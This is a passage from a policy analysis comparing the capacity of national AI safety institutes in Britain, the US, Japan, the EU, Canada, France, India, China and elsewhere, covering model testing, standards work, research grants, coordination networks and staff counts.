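DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluations. The ministry is praising its own institute, but use by other institutes would be good evidence of British capacity, since they are free to choose something else. It would be much weaker evidence of the capacity of the institutes that adopt it. An institute can install Inspect in an afternoon and run tests that others have written, but the software does not provide cyber experts, computing power or access to unreleased models. It also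 would not have saved the British team the months they spent building Zero Energy's network.

A disadvantage of shared software is that a scoring error in a test gives every institute that runs the test the same wrong answer. Their agreement may then look like independent confirmation.

### Finding a risk and fixing it

Critics of the British approach argue that finding a risk does not fix it, since the institute cannot order repairs or delay a release. Its own results give the critics some support, because after two years it was still finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

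The government's answer, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is that the institute works with developers to fix vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use. Both claims can be true, because a developer may repair each weakness the institute reports and the institute may then find a different one in the next model. The total number of vulnerabilities does not show how much the testing achieves. To judge that, one would need to know how many of the reported weaknesses developers repaired, whether the same attacks failed afterwards, and whether developers would have found the problems themselves.

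Developers have their own reasons to fix problems, since a safeguard that fails in public is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. Voluntary cooperation probably works best when the fix is cheap and the developer agrees there is a problem. It is least reliable when the fix would mean delaying a profitable model, which is the case the critics worry about most.

Zero Energy did not delay the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, within days of the institute's test. OpenAI itself rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", and the institute later said that its results supported that rating. The test provided independent evidence for a judgement the company had already made, and it led the NCSC to warn organisations that might be attacked. But it found a dangerous ability rather than a broken safeguard, so OpenAI had no single fault to repair, and a count of repaired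 safeguards would not include this work.

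## What makes up the capacity of an institute that writes standards and measurement methods?

An institute that writes standards and measurement methods needs people who understand measurement, the standing to bring companies and experts together, time to consult them, and some way of getting others to adopt the result. It can do much of this without access to unreleased models. But its work has an effect only when others use it, so its capacity depends partly on people outside the institute. The US centre, Japan's institute and the EU AI Office have all done this kind of work, though their legal powers are very different.

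### From a test to a standard

The path usually starts with a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent one, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the US centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions. Experts selected the questions, PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and Scale tried them on about 30 leading models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

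Measurement expertise means knowing what conclusions such a score can support. Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but a model can answer many chemistry questions correctly and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. To measure the help directly, testers would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

The next step is guidance, which has to work for people who did not invent the method. It tells them when to run a test, how to run it and how to report the result. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), companies that wanted to follow the institute's guides first had to turn them into specific test items and data, which took specialist knowledge and trial and error. The institute therefore released a free tool in September 2025 that contains test items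 and data.

Models can learn the answers to a test that circulates widely, so Scale kept the DualChem questions private. An institute that keeps its questions private could still publish its method for writing and scoring them, but outsiders could not repeat the original test.

Before finalizing guidance, the institute publishes a draft for consultation and revises it after companies and researchers point out what is unclear or impossible. The institute needs some authority to bring in experts, since they are busy and more likely to comment on a document they expect to matter.

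Guidance becomes a formal standard when a recognised standards organisation adopts it. For AI, much of this happens in SC 42, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Countries take part through national committees. The work is slow, and it is clerical as well as technical. Members of the Japanese institute's standards team have served as secretaries for Japan's side of SC 42 and two of its working groups. They also chaired the committees that drafted two related Japanese standards, and each committee met six times in a year.

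Someone then has to check whether a product or company meets the standard, a process called conformity assessment. SC 42 is still developing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for doing this with AI systems. Even an excellent standard changes little until companies adopt it and other countries recognise it.

### One document's progress: NIST AI 800-1

The US centre's best-known guideline recommends voluntary practices and has not become a standard. It covers how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. The centre published the first draft in July 2024.

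Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, praised the draft for acknowledging that developers cannot easily predict how a model will perform at larger scale, that the link between a measured ability and actual harm is unclear, and that methods for evaluating safeguards are new. SIIA asked the centre to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet offer technical guidance on how to carry them out.

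More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST, the measurement agency that hosts the centre. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025 with a new appendix on evaluating models and more advice for companies elsewhere in the supply chain. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research organisations, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

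Commenters on the second draft made new requests. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) proposed five changes, including one on risk thresholds. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed a clearer statement of what the guideline leaves out, such as preventing bias and unlawful discrimination.

Thresholds conflict with SIIA's "aspirational" label. A threshold is the level of danger at which a developer should act, so using one requires a test that measures the danger reliably. If the test is poor, a precise threshold only makes the guideline look more exact than it is. More consultation cannot settle this disagreement, because settling it requires a better test.

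Comments on the guideline's second draft closed in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called the guideline a draft, though the update relied on information from August 2025. Companies can use a draft, but standards organisations and foreign governments have less reason to build on an unfinished text.

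The centre had enough expertise to draft the guideline and enough standing to attract serious comments, but it has not finished the guideline. Someone counting its output could accurately record either two publications or no finished guideline.

### Where the US centre's capacity ends

NIST also tests AI under its own name. In July 2026 it announced a platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. This should make the grades more trustworthy, for the same reason that Scale kept its questions private.

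This platform adds to American public testing capacity, but how much it adds to the centre's own capacity depends on how often the centre can borrow its data, software or specialists. Outsiders cannot easily find out how often that is, or whether the platform or the centre would get priority if both needed the same expert.

DualChem raises a similar problem outside the government. The centre chose the subject, chemistry, and contributed knowledge of national security risks, while Scale, a company, brought experience in building tests. Their agreement, announced in February 2025, lets them do research together. The centre gained a test that it might have struggled to build alone, but its staff and budget figures would not show Scale's share of the work.

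The size of the American centre's staff is uncertain. On 31 March 2026, Japan's institute put it at about 60. A week later, the Japanese Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening that institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), gave a figure of about 30 for 2024. In September, an article in the Korean newspaper 이데일리, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), counted 34 American evaluation staff. The centre may have grown and then shrunk, or the higher figure may include NIST employees who work with it part of the time.

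A practical way to separate the centre's capacity from NIST's is to ask what the United States would lose if the centre closed. NIST could probably keep its evaluation platform, so the platform belongs mainly to NIST. The partnership with Scale would be at greater risk, since it grew out of the company's dealings with the centre. This test takes some guesswork, but it is better than counting everything NIST does or only the staff on the centre's payroll.

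### Japan's institute

Japan's institute ruled out doing its own research and development when it opened in February 2024, and guides became its main product. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* sets out what to examine in an AI system. The institute takes safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. A March 2025 revision of the guide added examples for systems that handle images and other material besides text.

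A companion guide explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The revised edition includes detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype, so that a company can follow the steps itself. Other guides cover data quality, AI incident response and the job of a chief AI officer. Most of this is for ordinary businesses that build or use AI systems, rather than for the few companies that train the most advanced models.

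The institute's structure lets it bring together a wide range of organisations. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in it, and more than 30 organisations joined its working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. About ten companies also gave feedback on its testing tool. But the institute complains that its many layers of governance and its partners' different information rules make it hard to respond quickly. These figures also count only who took part. The number of companies that now test their systems as the guides recommend would be a better sign of uptake.

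In April 2026 the Cabinet Office concluded that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models, and that it had produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money. The institute had not looked for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The Cabinet Office was arguing for a stronger institute and had a reason to stress its failings, but it gave specific examples. The institute had supplied other countries, under its own name, with test data made by the National Institute of Informatics, and it had hired NEC and other contractors to develop an automated tool.

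Commissioning useful work is a real ability, and a small institute may be wise to rely on it. But anyone who judged the institute by its publications would credit about 30 people, some of them part-time, with work that outside researchers and engineers did.

The government has since changed the institute's role. In December 2025 the prime minister told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets interim targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, up from ¥380 million in the previous year's. Part of the new money pays another public laboratory to study the safety of robots that work alongside people, so the increase overstates the growth in the institute's own testing.

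*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), dated 14 July, makes the Japan AI Safety Institute responsible for the technical evaluation of models and calls for it to evaluate highly capable ones proactively. The institute has also reorganised. In March it had six teams, including one for standards. By July, its overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) showed three teams, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

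Japan therefore no longer wants its institute to keep to the original limit on research. But in the July plan, recruiting technical staff and preparing a place to run evaluations were still future tasks, so the ability to test advanced models was then mostly an ambition. The institute is still closer to a standards and measurement body than to an in-house evaluator, and the number of tests it runs over the next two years will show whether that is changing.

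Its guides may also gain legal weight. Under the current AI law, the government can investigate and advise companies but cannot punish them. In November 2026, a government working group considered a draft that would require companies with high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the state, and let the government issue orders backed by penalties. The institute's role was still under discussion, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

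### When guidance carries legal force

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice describes how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties either way. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU AI Office expects a provider either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. By contrast, a company that ignores the American guideline on misuse does not have to explain itself to NIST.

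The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says that during that year its AI Office held technical discussions with providers about how they assessed and reduced risks, and that most of the relevant providers signed the code.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information can by itself lead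 to a fine.

The Office used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies.

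On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. Nothing so far indicates that the Office has fined a provider, forced one to open a model for testing or ordered a recall.

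### What legal authority adds, and what staff add

Legal authority helps an institute most with obtaining information and getting others to follow its guidance. The AI Office can write to dozens of companies at once and expect answers, while the British institute has to maintain a voluntary relationship with each developer. Authority also gives companies a reason to read a code they might otherwise ignore.

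Legal backing does much less to improve the quality of the guidance. A law cannot make a weak test measure the right thing, and a code that relies on a weak test may lead companies to spend money on the wrong precautions. A mistake is also worse in legally backed guidance than in voluntary guidance, because companies are less free to ignore it.

Staff determine what an institute can do with the information it receives. Suppose 30 companies each sent the AI Office 200 pages. Its staff would have to read 6,000 pages and notice any test that could not support the company's conclusion. An office without enough specialists could punish a company for failing to reply but might accept a misleading reply. Testing the companies' models would take still more expertise.

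The EU AI Office may not have enough people for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that Professor Abate, who works on the verification and control of AI systems, has been appointed lead scientific adviser. One adviser can improve the Office's judgement but cannot replace a testing team.

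Authority and expertise can sometimes partly replace each other. A respected technical team may persuade developers to share models that the law does not require them to share, and a legal power may give a less respected team the same access. A body with strong powers and few specialists would probably gain more from hiring than from further powers. If companies ignore an expert body's guidance, a legal duty on those companies may help it more than another ten experts would.

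### Do the institutes duplicate existing standards organisations?

Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that critics of the first institutes argued they might repeat the work of existing organisations, including standards bodies. The objection has some force because ISO and IEC already have a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and Japan's institute has since published a guide and a manual on how a chief AI officer should organise much the same work. A company may reasonably wonder which document to follow, and experts who are writing one are not available to write the other.

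The institutes arguably supply work that standards organisations need. Formal standards record what experts broadly agree on, and for the most advanced models there is often too little agreement to record. The American draft on misuse acknowledged that even the methods for evaluating safeguards were new. Someone has to develop and try out such methods before they can become standards. The Japanese institute's staff also work inside SC 42, where they can pass on what they have learned, so that institute contributes to the standards organisation rather than competing with it.

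Speed is another reason to have both. The EU expected formal standards to support its main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay that depended on whether the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, whose providers could rely on the code of practice, began on time. The high-risk rules cover many more industries and uses, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that a specialised office can produce usable guidance while formal standards are still being developed.

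These replies work best for tests of new and dangerous capabilities, and less well for general advice on data quality or company organisation, where established bodies already have expertise and an institute needs to show what its own version adds. Japan's institute tries to limit the confusion with "crosswalks", documents that match the contents of one guide to another. A company that already follows the American framework for managing AI risk can use one to see which parts of the Japanese business guidelines it still has to read.

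## What makes up the capacity of an institute that mainly funds research?

Some governments pay outside researchers to study AI safety instead of hiring a large technical staff. The government sets aside the money, an intermediary invites applications and picks the projects, and universities or laboratories do the work. This requires a multi-year budget, people who can judge proposals, and enough researchers who want to apply. An institute can have all three and still employ very few people, and Canada's is the clearest example.

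### Where Canada's C$50 million goes

Canada created its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A dedicated office in the industry ministry handles policy and international work, and research runs through two streams, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister.

More than half of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's money goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organisation in Toronto. The grants register of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists an agreement with CIFAR worth C$27 million that runs from November 2024 to March 2029. In the research stream that CIFAR runs, researchers propose questions and CIFAR chooses among them. In the other stream, the government chooses the subjects and the National Research Council, a federal research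 agency, runs the projects. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives cybersecurity and national security as examples of government priorities.

The remaining C$23 million has to cover both the council's research and the ministry's office, and the briefing does not give a figure for each. It lists 13 council projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new tests for AI models.

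CIFAR's grants are easier to follow. The first ten, called Catalyst Grants, each pay for up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR then funded two larger teams, called Solution Networks (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). In 2026 it added four projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). It then announced a second group of Catalyst Projects (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

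| Announced | Projects | Money | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Grants | C$100,000 each for one year | Misinformation, foreign interference, private data that models memorise |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | C$700,000 each over two years | AI-generated evidence in court, bias against dialects |
| February 2026 | 4 alignment projects | C$165,000 each for one year | Groups of AI agents, corrective training, very rare failures |
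| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst Projects | Over C$1 million in all | Political persuasion, Indigenous governance, certifying AI for professional work |

In total, CIFAR had awarded a little over C$4 million, or about 15% of its money, to 24 projects in roughly the first third of the agreement. It had probably spent more than that because it also has running costs, but some of the C$4 million was not due to reach researchers until 2027.

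The projects range from pure theory to experiments with voters. One of the first ten, led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. A 2026 project will compare people who talk to the same chatbot repeatedly with people who talk to it once, to see whose political attitudes change more.

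Another project, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, deals with failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a tester who sends 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. An evaluator such as the UK institute could use the resulting methods, even though the university that developed them may never have tested an unreleased model.

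The programme has fewer publications to show so far. In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) reports C$2.4 million, 12 projects and more than 55 experts, but doesn't say how many papers were produced. The article highlights a study by Toronto's Vector Institute on how reliable and accurate 11 leading models are. The Canadian institute itself has helped publish joint test results and a research agenda on AI-generated content. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose, came out only in July 2026 (Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*).

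Canada also does some testing. It contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual exercise led by Singapore and the UK, and it has an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere to collaborate on safety research and testing. But most of the work it pays for is research, and most of the researchers are employed by other organizations.

### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore built its institute on the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. This is closer to hosting research than to CIFAR's system of grants, because the institute and many of the researchers it relies on are in the same place. The centre's S$50 million setup grant predates its safety role, so the whole sum should not be counted as an AI safety budget. A university-based institute can also help to lead tests, as Singapore's did in the multilingual exercise.

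South Korea's AI safety institute is inside ETRI, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The safety institute's mandate is to evaluate models and do research, not to give grants, so it is a research-funding programme only in the loose sense that the state funds ETRI. It has taken part in joint testing, but its own testing team is tiny. The newspaper 이데일리 counted six evaluation staff in South Korea in September 2026.

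As with the US centre and NIST, the true figure depends on how many engineers the institute can borrow from its host, ETRI. Six is about right if they are all busy with other projects, but a serious underestimate if the institute can have twenty of them for a month when a new model comes out.

### The UK institute as a funder

An institute that mainly tests models can also be a large funder. In autumn 2024, the UK institute opened its Systemic Safety Grants to fund research on how society can protect itself from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. It planned to spend £4 million on about 20 projects in the first phase, with up to £200,000 for each, according to Quinn's *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*. BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* reported that the money was part of an £8.5 million fund. A separate Challenge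 Fund also offered up to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

The Alignment Project is much bigger. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Canada has promised CIFAR about the same number of Canadian dollars in total up to 2029, so this one round is worth more, because the pound is worth more than the Canadian dollar. Grantees can also get computing power, and advice from the institute's own alignment researchers. Having technical staff is an advantage here, because people who do similar research can help shape a project as well as fund it.

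Some of the money comes from outside the UK. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian institutes. The size of the fund therefore depends on the UK institute's ability to attract and keep partners as well as on its own budget. In February 2026 the government expected a second round, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

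### Results come years after the money

Canada's agreement with CIFAR began in November 2024, and CIFAR announced its first one-year grants seven months later. The Solution Networks will run until late 2027, and academic papers often take many more months to appear. A comparison of the Canadian and British institutes in early 2026 would therefore have found mostly budgets and project titles for Canada and finished tests for Britain. This would have fairly reflected what each had delivered by then, but it would have been a poor guide to what Canada's funding would eventually produce.

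The delay can also make a programme look more active than it is. If Canada stopped awarding grants tomorrow, papers from earlier grants would keep coming out for a couple of years, so the publication count would hardly change at first.

One remedy is to compare each year's results with the grants made two or three years earlier. This gives a better idea of value for money, but it describes the programme as it used to be. It also doesn't stop research from becoming outdated as AI changes. A study of how one chatbot persuades voters may appear after its developer has replaced the model. Jiang's statistical methods should stay useful for longer because they don't depend on any particular model.

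### The experts work for someone else

Suppose officials learn that a new model can help people attack power stations. The head of the UK institute can assign its testers to the problem immediately. Canada's ministry can ask professors with CIFAR grants for help, and many would surely want to give it, but their grants do not oblige them to. They work for universities, have classes to teach and received the money to answer different questions. They may also lack the security clearance to see the evidence.

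Davidson describes CIFAR's programme as an independent research engine for the institute. Independent researchers can publish findings that embarrass the government and pursue questions that officials would not have thought of, but officials cannot easily redirect their work. Officials have more say over the National Research Council's projects because they choose the subjects. A dollar spent at the council therefore probably buys more help in an emergency than a dollar given to CIFAR, even though both come out of the same C$50 million.

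Some of the expertise develops in organisations outside government. Amii, Canada's national AI institute in Edmonton, spent 2025 building its own trust and safety team and working with the CIFAR programme, according to Amii (2026). A government could call on such specialists more easily if it signed contracts with them and arranged their security clearances in advance. The number who had agreed to this would be a useful measure of capacity, and a much better one for emergencies than the number of experts who have received a grant.

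### The same project can appear several times

The two Solution Networks show how easily this happens. CIFAR counts both as its projects. York University's *York-led research teams to develop solutions for AI fairness and safety* presents them as the work of teams that York leads, and the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety* presents them as grants to its own professors. All three descriptions are reasonable, but someone who added up the announcements would count six projects instead of two. The International Development Research Centre, another Canadian public body, helps pay for the network on dialects, as Brooks noted, so it could claim that one too.

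The same project can also be counted in two countries. The four alignment projects that Canada funds are part of the British-led Alignment Project and are also among CIFAR's 24. Adding about 60 British projects to the 24 Canadian ones would give 84, when there may be only 80. Funding can be counted twice too. In July 2025 Canada's institute promised C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, according to the Government of Canada (2025). That sum is Canadian spending, but it is probably also part of the total that the UK institute reports.

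A comparison can avoid most double counting by listing money under the funder that provides it and people under the institution where they work. The C$1 million would then count only as Canadian funding, however many partners mentioned it, and a postdoctoral researcher at Waterloo would count once, as a member of Waterloo's staff. Every funder and university would also need to use the same identifying number for each project.

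### What a country gets from funding research

The main argument for this type of institute is that it builds up a field. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the CIFAR programme's co-directors wanted to create a community of AI safety researchers. One aim of the ministry's agreement with CIFAR is to train and retain skilled people. The first ten grants could support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers, some of whom may later test models for the government or teach people who go on to do so.

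The UK institute's history gives this argument some support. The institute recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It could hire them because companies and universities had spent years training and paying such people. A country with fewer such people might get few qualified applicants for testing jobs.

The argument has two problems. First, some grantees would have done the work anyway. Bengio, for example, was already interested in AI safety before he received C$100,000. Second, newly trained researchers can take jobs with AI companies or move abroad, where the Canadian government would find them harder to recruit. The number of funded postdoctoral researchers still working on AI safety in Canada three years later would be a better measure of success than the number of grants.

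Funding research also suits countries whose institutes cannot get access to unreleased models. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) points out that the most capable models are often unreleased and urges Canada and the EU to demand visibility together. Until they get it, a Canadian mathematician can still work on guarantees for groups of AI agents, and a physicist can use simulated data to study how models learn. This research would have continued in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, but it could not have shown Canadian officials what those models could do.

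Canada can fill some of that gap through its allies. In October 2026 it renewed an agreement with Britain that pairs Canadian research with British testing, and the two governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). This costs much less than building an institute the size of Britain's, but it leaves Canada dependent on access that Britain itself cannot guarantee.

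Canada also wants to do more testing of its own. Its institute's mandate included testing from the start, though at the launch officials had not decided whether to examine models before release, The Logic reported. In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to track new risks, advance research and evaluate models, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) confirms that this is in addition to the first C$50 million. If the institute uses the money to hire testers, the number who come from CIFAR's projects will be some of the first direct evidence of whether the grants built a field the state can recruit from.

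## What makes up the capacity of an institute that coordinates other bodies?

In a coordination network, a small secretariat organises the joint work while each member keeps its own staff, budget and head. The secretariat needs members with the right skills, a plan they accept, and some way of getting them to spend time on it. France, India and China have each chosen a version of this arrangement. Kenya belongs to the International Network but has only an envoy and no institute.

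### France's INESIA

France launched its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, or INESIA, on 31 January 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explains that INESIA has no legal personality because the government did not create a new entity. Two government offices steer it: the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business.

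INESIA has four members, according to LNE (2025), itself a member. LNE is the national metrology laboratory and tests how well products work, including AI systems. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency and part of the SGDSN. Inria does public research in computer science. PEReN, a unit in the economy ministry, gives regulators technical help with digital services. If a hospital wanted to use a new AI model, ANSSI could try to break into it, LNE could measure how often it made mistakes, Inria could develop a test if none existed, and PEReN could explain the results to a regulator.

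Britain's institute was already more than a year old when the French government presented INESIA as a first in Europe in Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). INESIA's form was new, however, since Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together specialist bodies that France already had.

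INESIA has the support of France 2030, a state investment plan, but no published budget of its own. It has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or receive a grant in its own name, and any money has to go through the state or a member. For example, LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme in September 2026 on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. France 2030 funds the programme, which covers the same subject as INESIA, but Inria runs it as the state's agency for digital research.

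INESIA's own published work is modest. It has produced a short guide for the International Network and taken part in joint testing with other countries. Its members have published much more under their own names, and it is often unclear whether INESIA deserves any credit for that work.

A paper on the cyber risks of AI shows the difficulty, because it could be mistaken for INESIA's first product. ANSSI presented it on 7 February 2025, and the other three members of INESIA co-signed it. So did 19 foreign partners and two French bodies outside INESIA, the defence ministry's AI agency and the data protection authority. The paper came out a week after INESIA's launch, so nearly all the work on it must have come before.

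### India's hub and spokes

India's institute has a mandate that points towards guidance and standards, but it is organised as a network. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research centres and companies join a central hub and take on projects. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme.

The programme has chosen 13 projects in two rounds. A government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament, lists the themes of the first eight. They include reducing bias, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. In the second round, a committee picked five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Their subjects include bias audits and stress tests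 of systems.

Both calls for projects opened before the minister announced the institute in January 2025. The 13 projects are therefore good evidence of what the IndiaAI Mission can commission, but little evidence of what the institute has added.

India's plan addresses one weakness of the French arrangement. According to IndiaAI, each partner has to set up a dedicated "cell" for the institute's work, and the institute assigns work to the cells and can change the assignments as needs change. If the cells work as planned, an outsider could estimate the institute's capacity roughly by counting the people in them. But a university could name ten professors as its cell while they continue their usual research, so the count would also have to record how much time each person spends on the institute's work.

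### China's association

China's AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Several Chinese research institutions set it up together, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The Chinese government may have preferred a network because the alternative was to choose one institution over the others. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* had described bodies in Beijing and Shanghai competing for promotion to the national level, and the Beijing body was already abbreviating its name to "Beijing-AISI".

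Observers disagree about whether the association is a state institute. A note added in August 2025 to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* calls it China's official counterpart to the institutes elsewhere, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts China among the few jurisdictions with a dedicated institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it only a "self-described counterpart".

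The best evidence for the association's official status is that it says it represents China in dealings with foreign institutes, and that an official list of summit events labelled it China's equivalent of such an institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reports both details and takes them as a sign that the government had put the association forward. A group of Chinese academics would be very unlikely to claim to represent China at a summit attended by a vice premier if the government objected.

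But permission to speak for China is different from money or authority. When DigiChina looked at the association's website, it was only in English and gave few details, which suggests it was meant for foreign readers. The association hosted an event at the Paris summit, but the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua University institute organised it, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

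The state also does important safety work outside the association. China's internet regulator relies on a technical standards committee, TC260, to update the national AI safety framework every year, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. The same article predicted that a new world AI organisation China was promoting would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

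The association is probably a representative that the state accepts. Nothing public shows that it can direct its members or test a model with its own staff. A comparison of diplomatic reach could reasonably include it, but a comparison of testing capacity should cover the member institutions instead.

### Kenya's envoy

Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported that Ambassador Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy for Technology, represented the country at the founding of the International Network. Kenya was the only African member, so there is some value in having an envoy who can speak for the country, negotiate and pass on what other members have learned. But an envoy's office does not do laboratory work, so the people for any Kenyan test would have to come from a university, a company or another public body.

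Kenya's envoy has little to coordinate yet. The country has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, and most of its AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). A foreign funder could therefore have more say than the envoy over what Kenyan researchers study.

Kenya may soon have more formal bodies for governing AI. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal for a steering committee, a council established by law, a secretariat in the digital ministry and technical working groups. The proposal would spread the work across ministries, regulators and county governments. This could improve Kenya's ability to govern AI without adding anyone who can test a model.

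### Three ways to count INESIA

The narrowest way to compare INESIA's staff with the British institute's, which includes more than 100 technical people, is to count only INESIA's own employees. It has none, because a body without legal personality cannot employ anyone in its own name. The officials who run it work for the SGDSN and the DGE, and France does not seem to have published how many there are.

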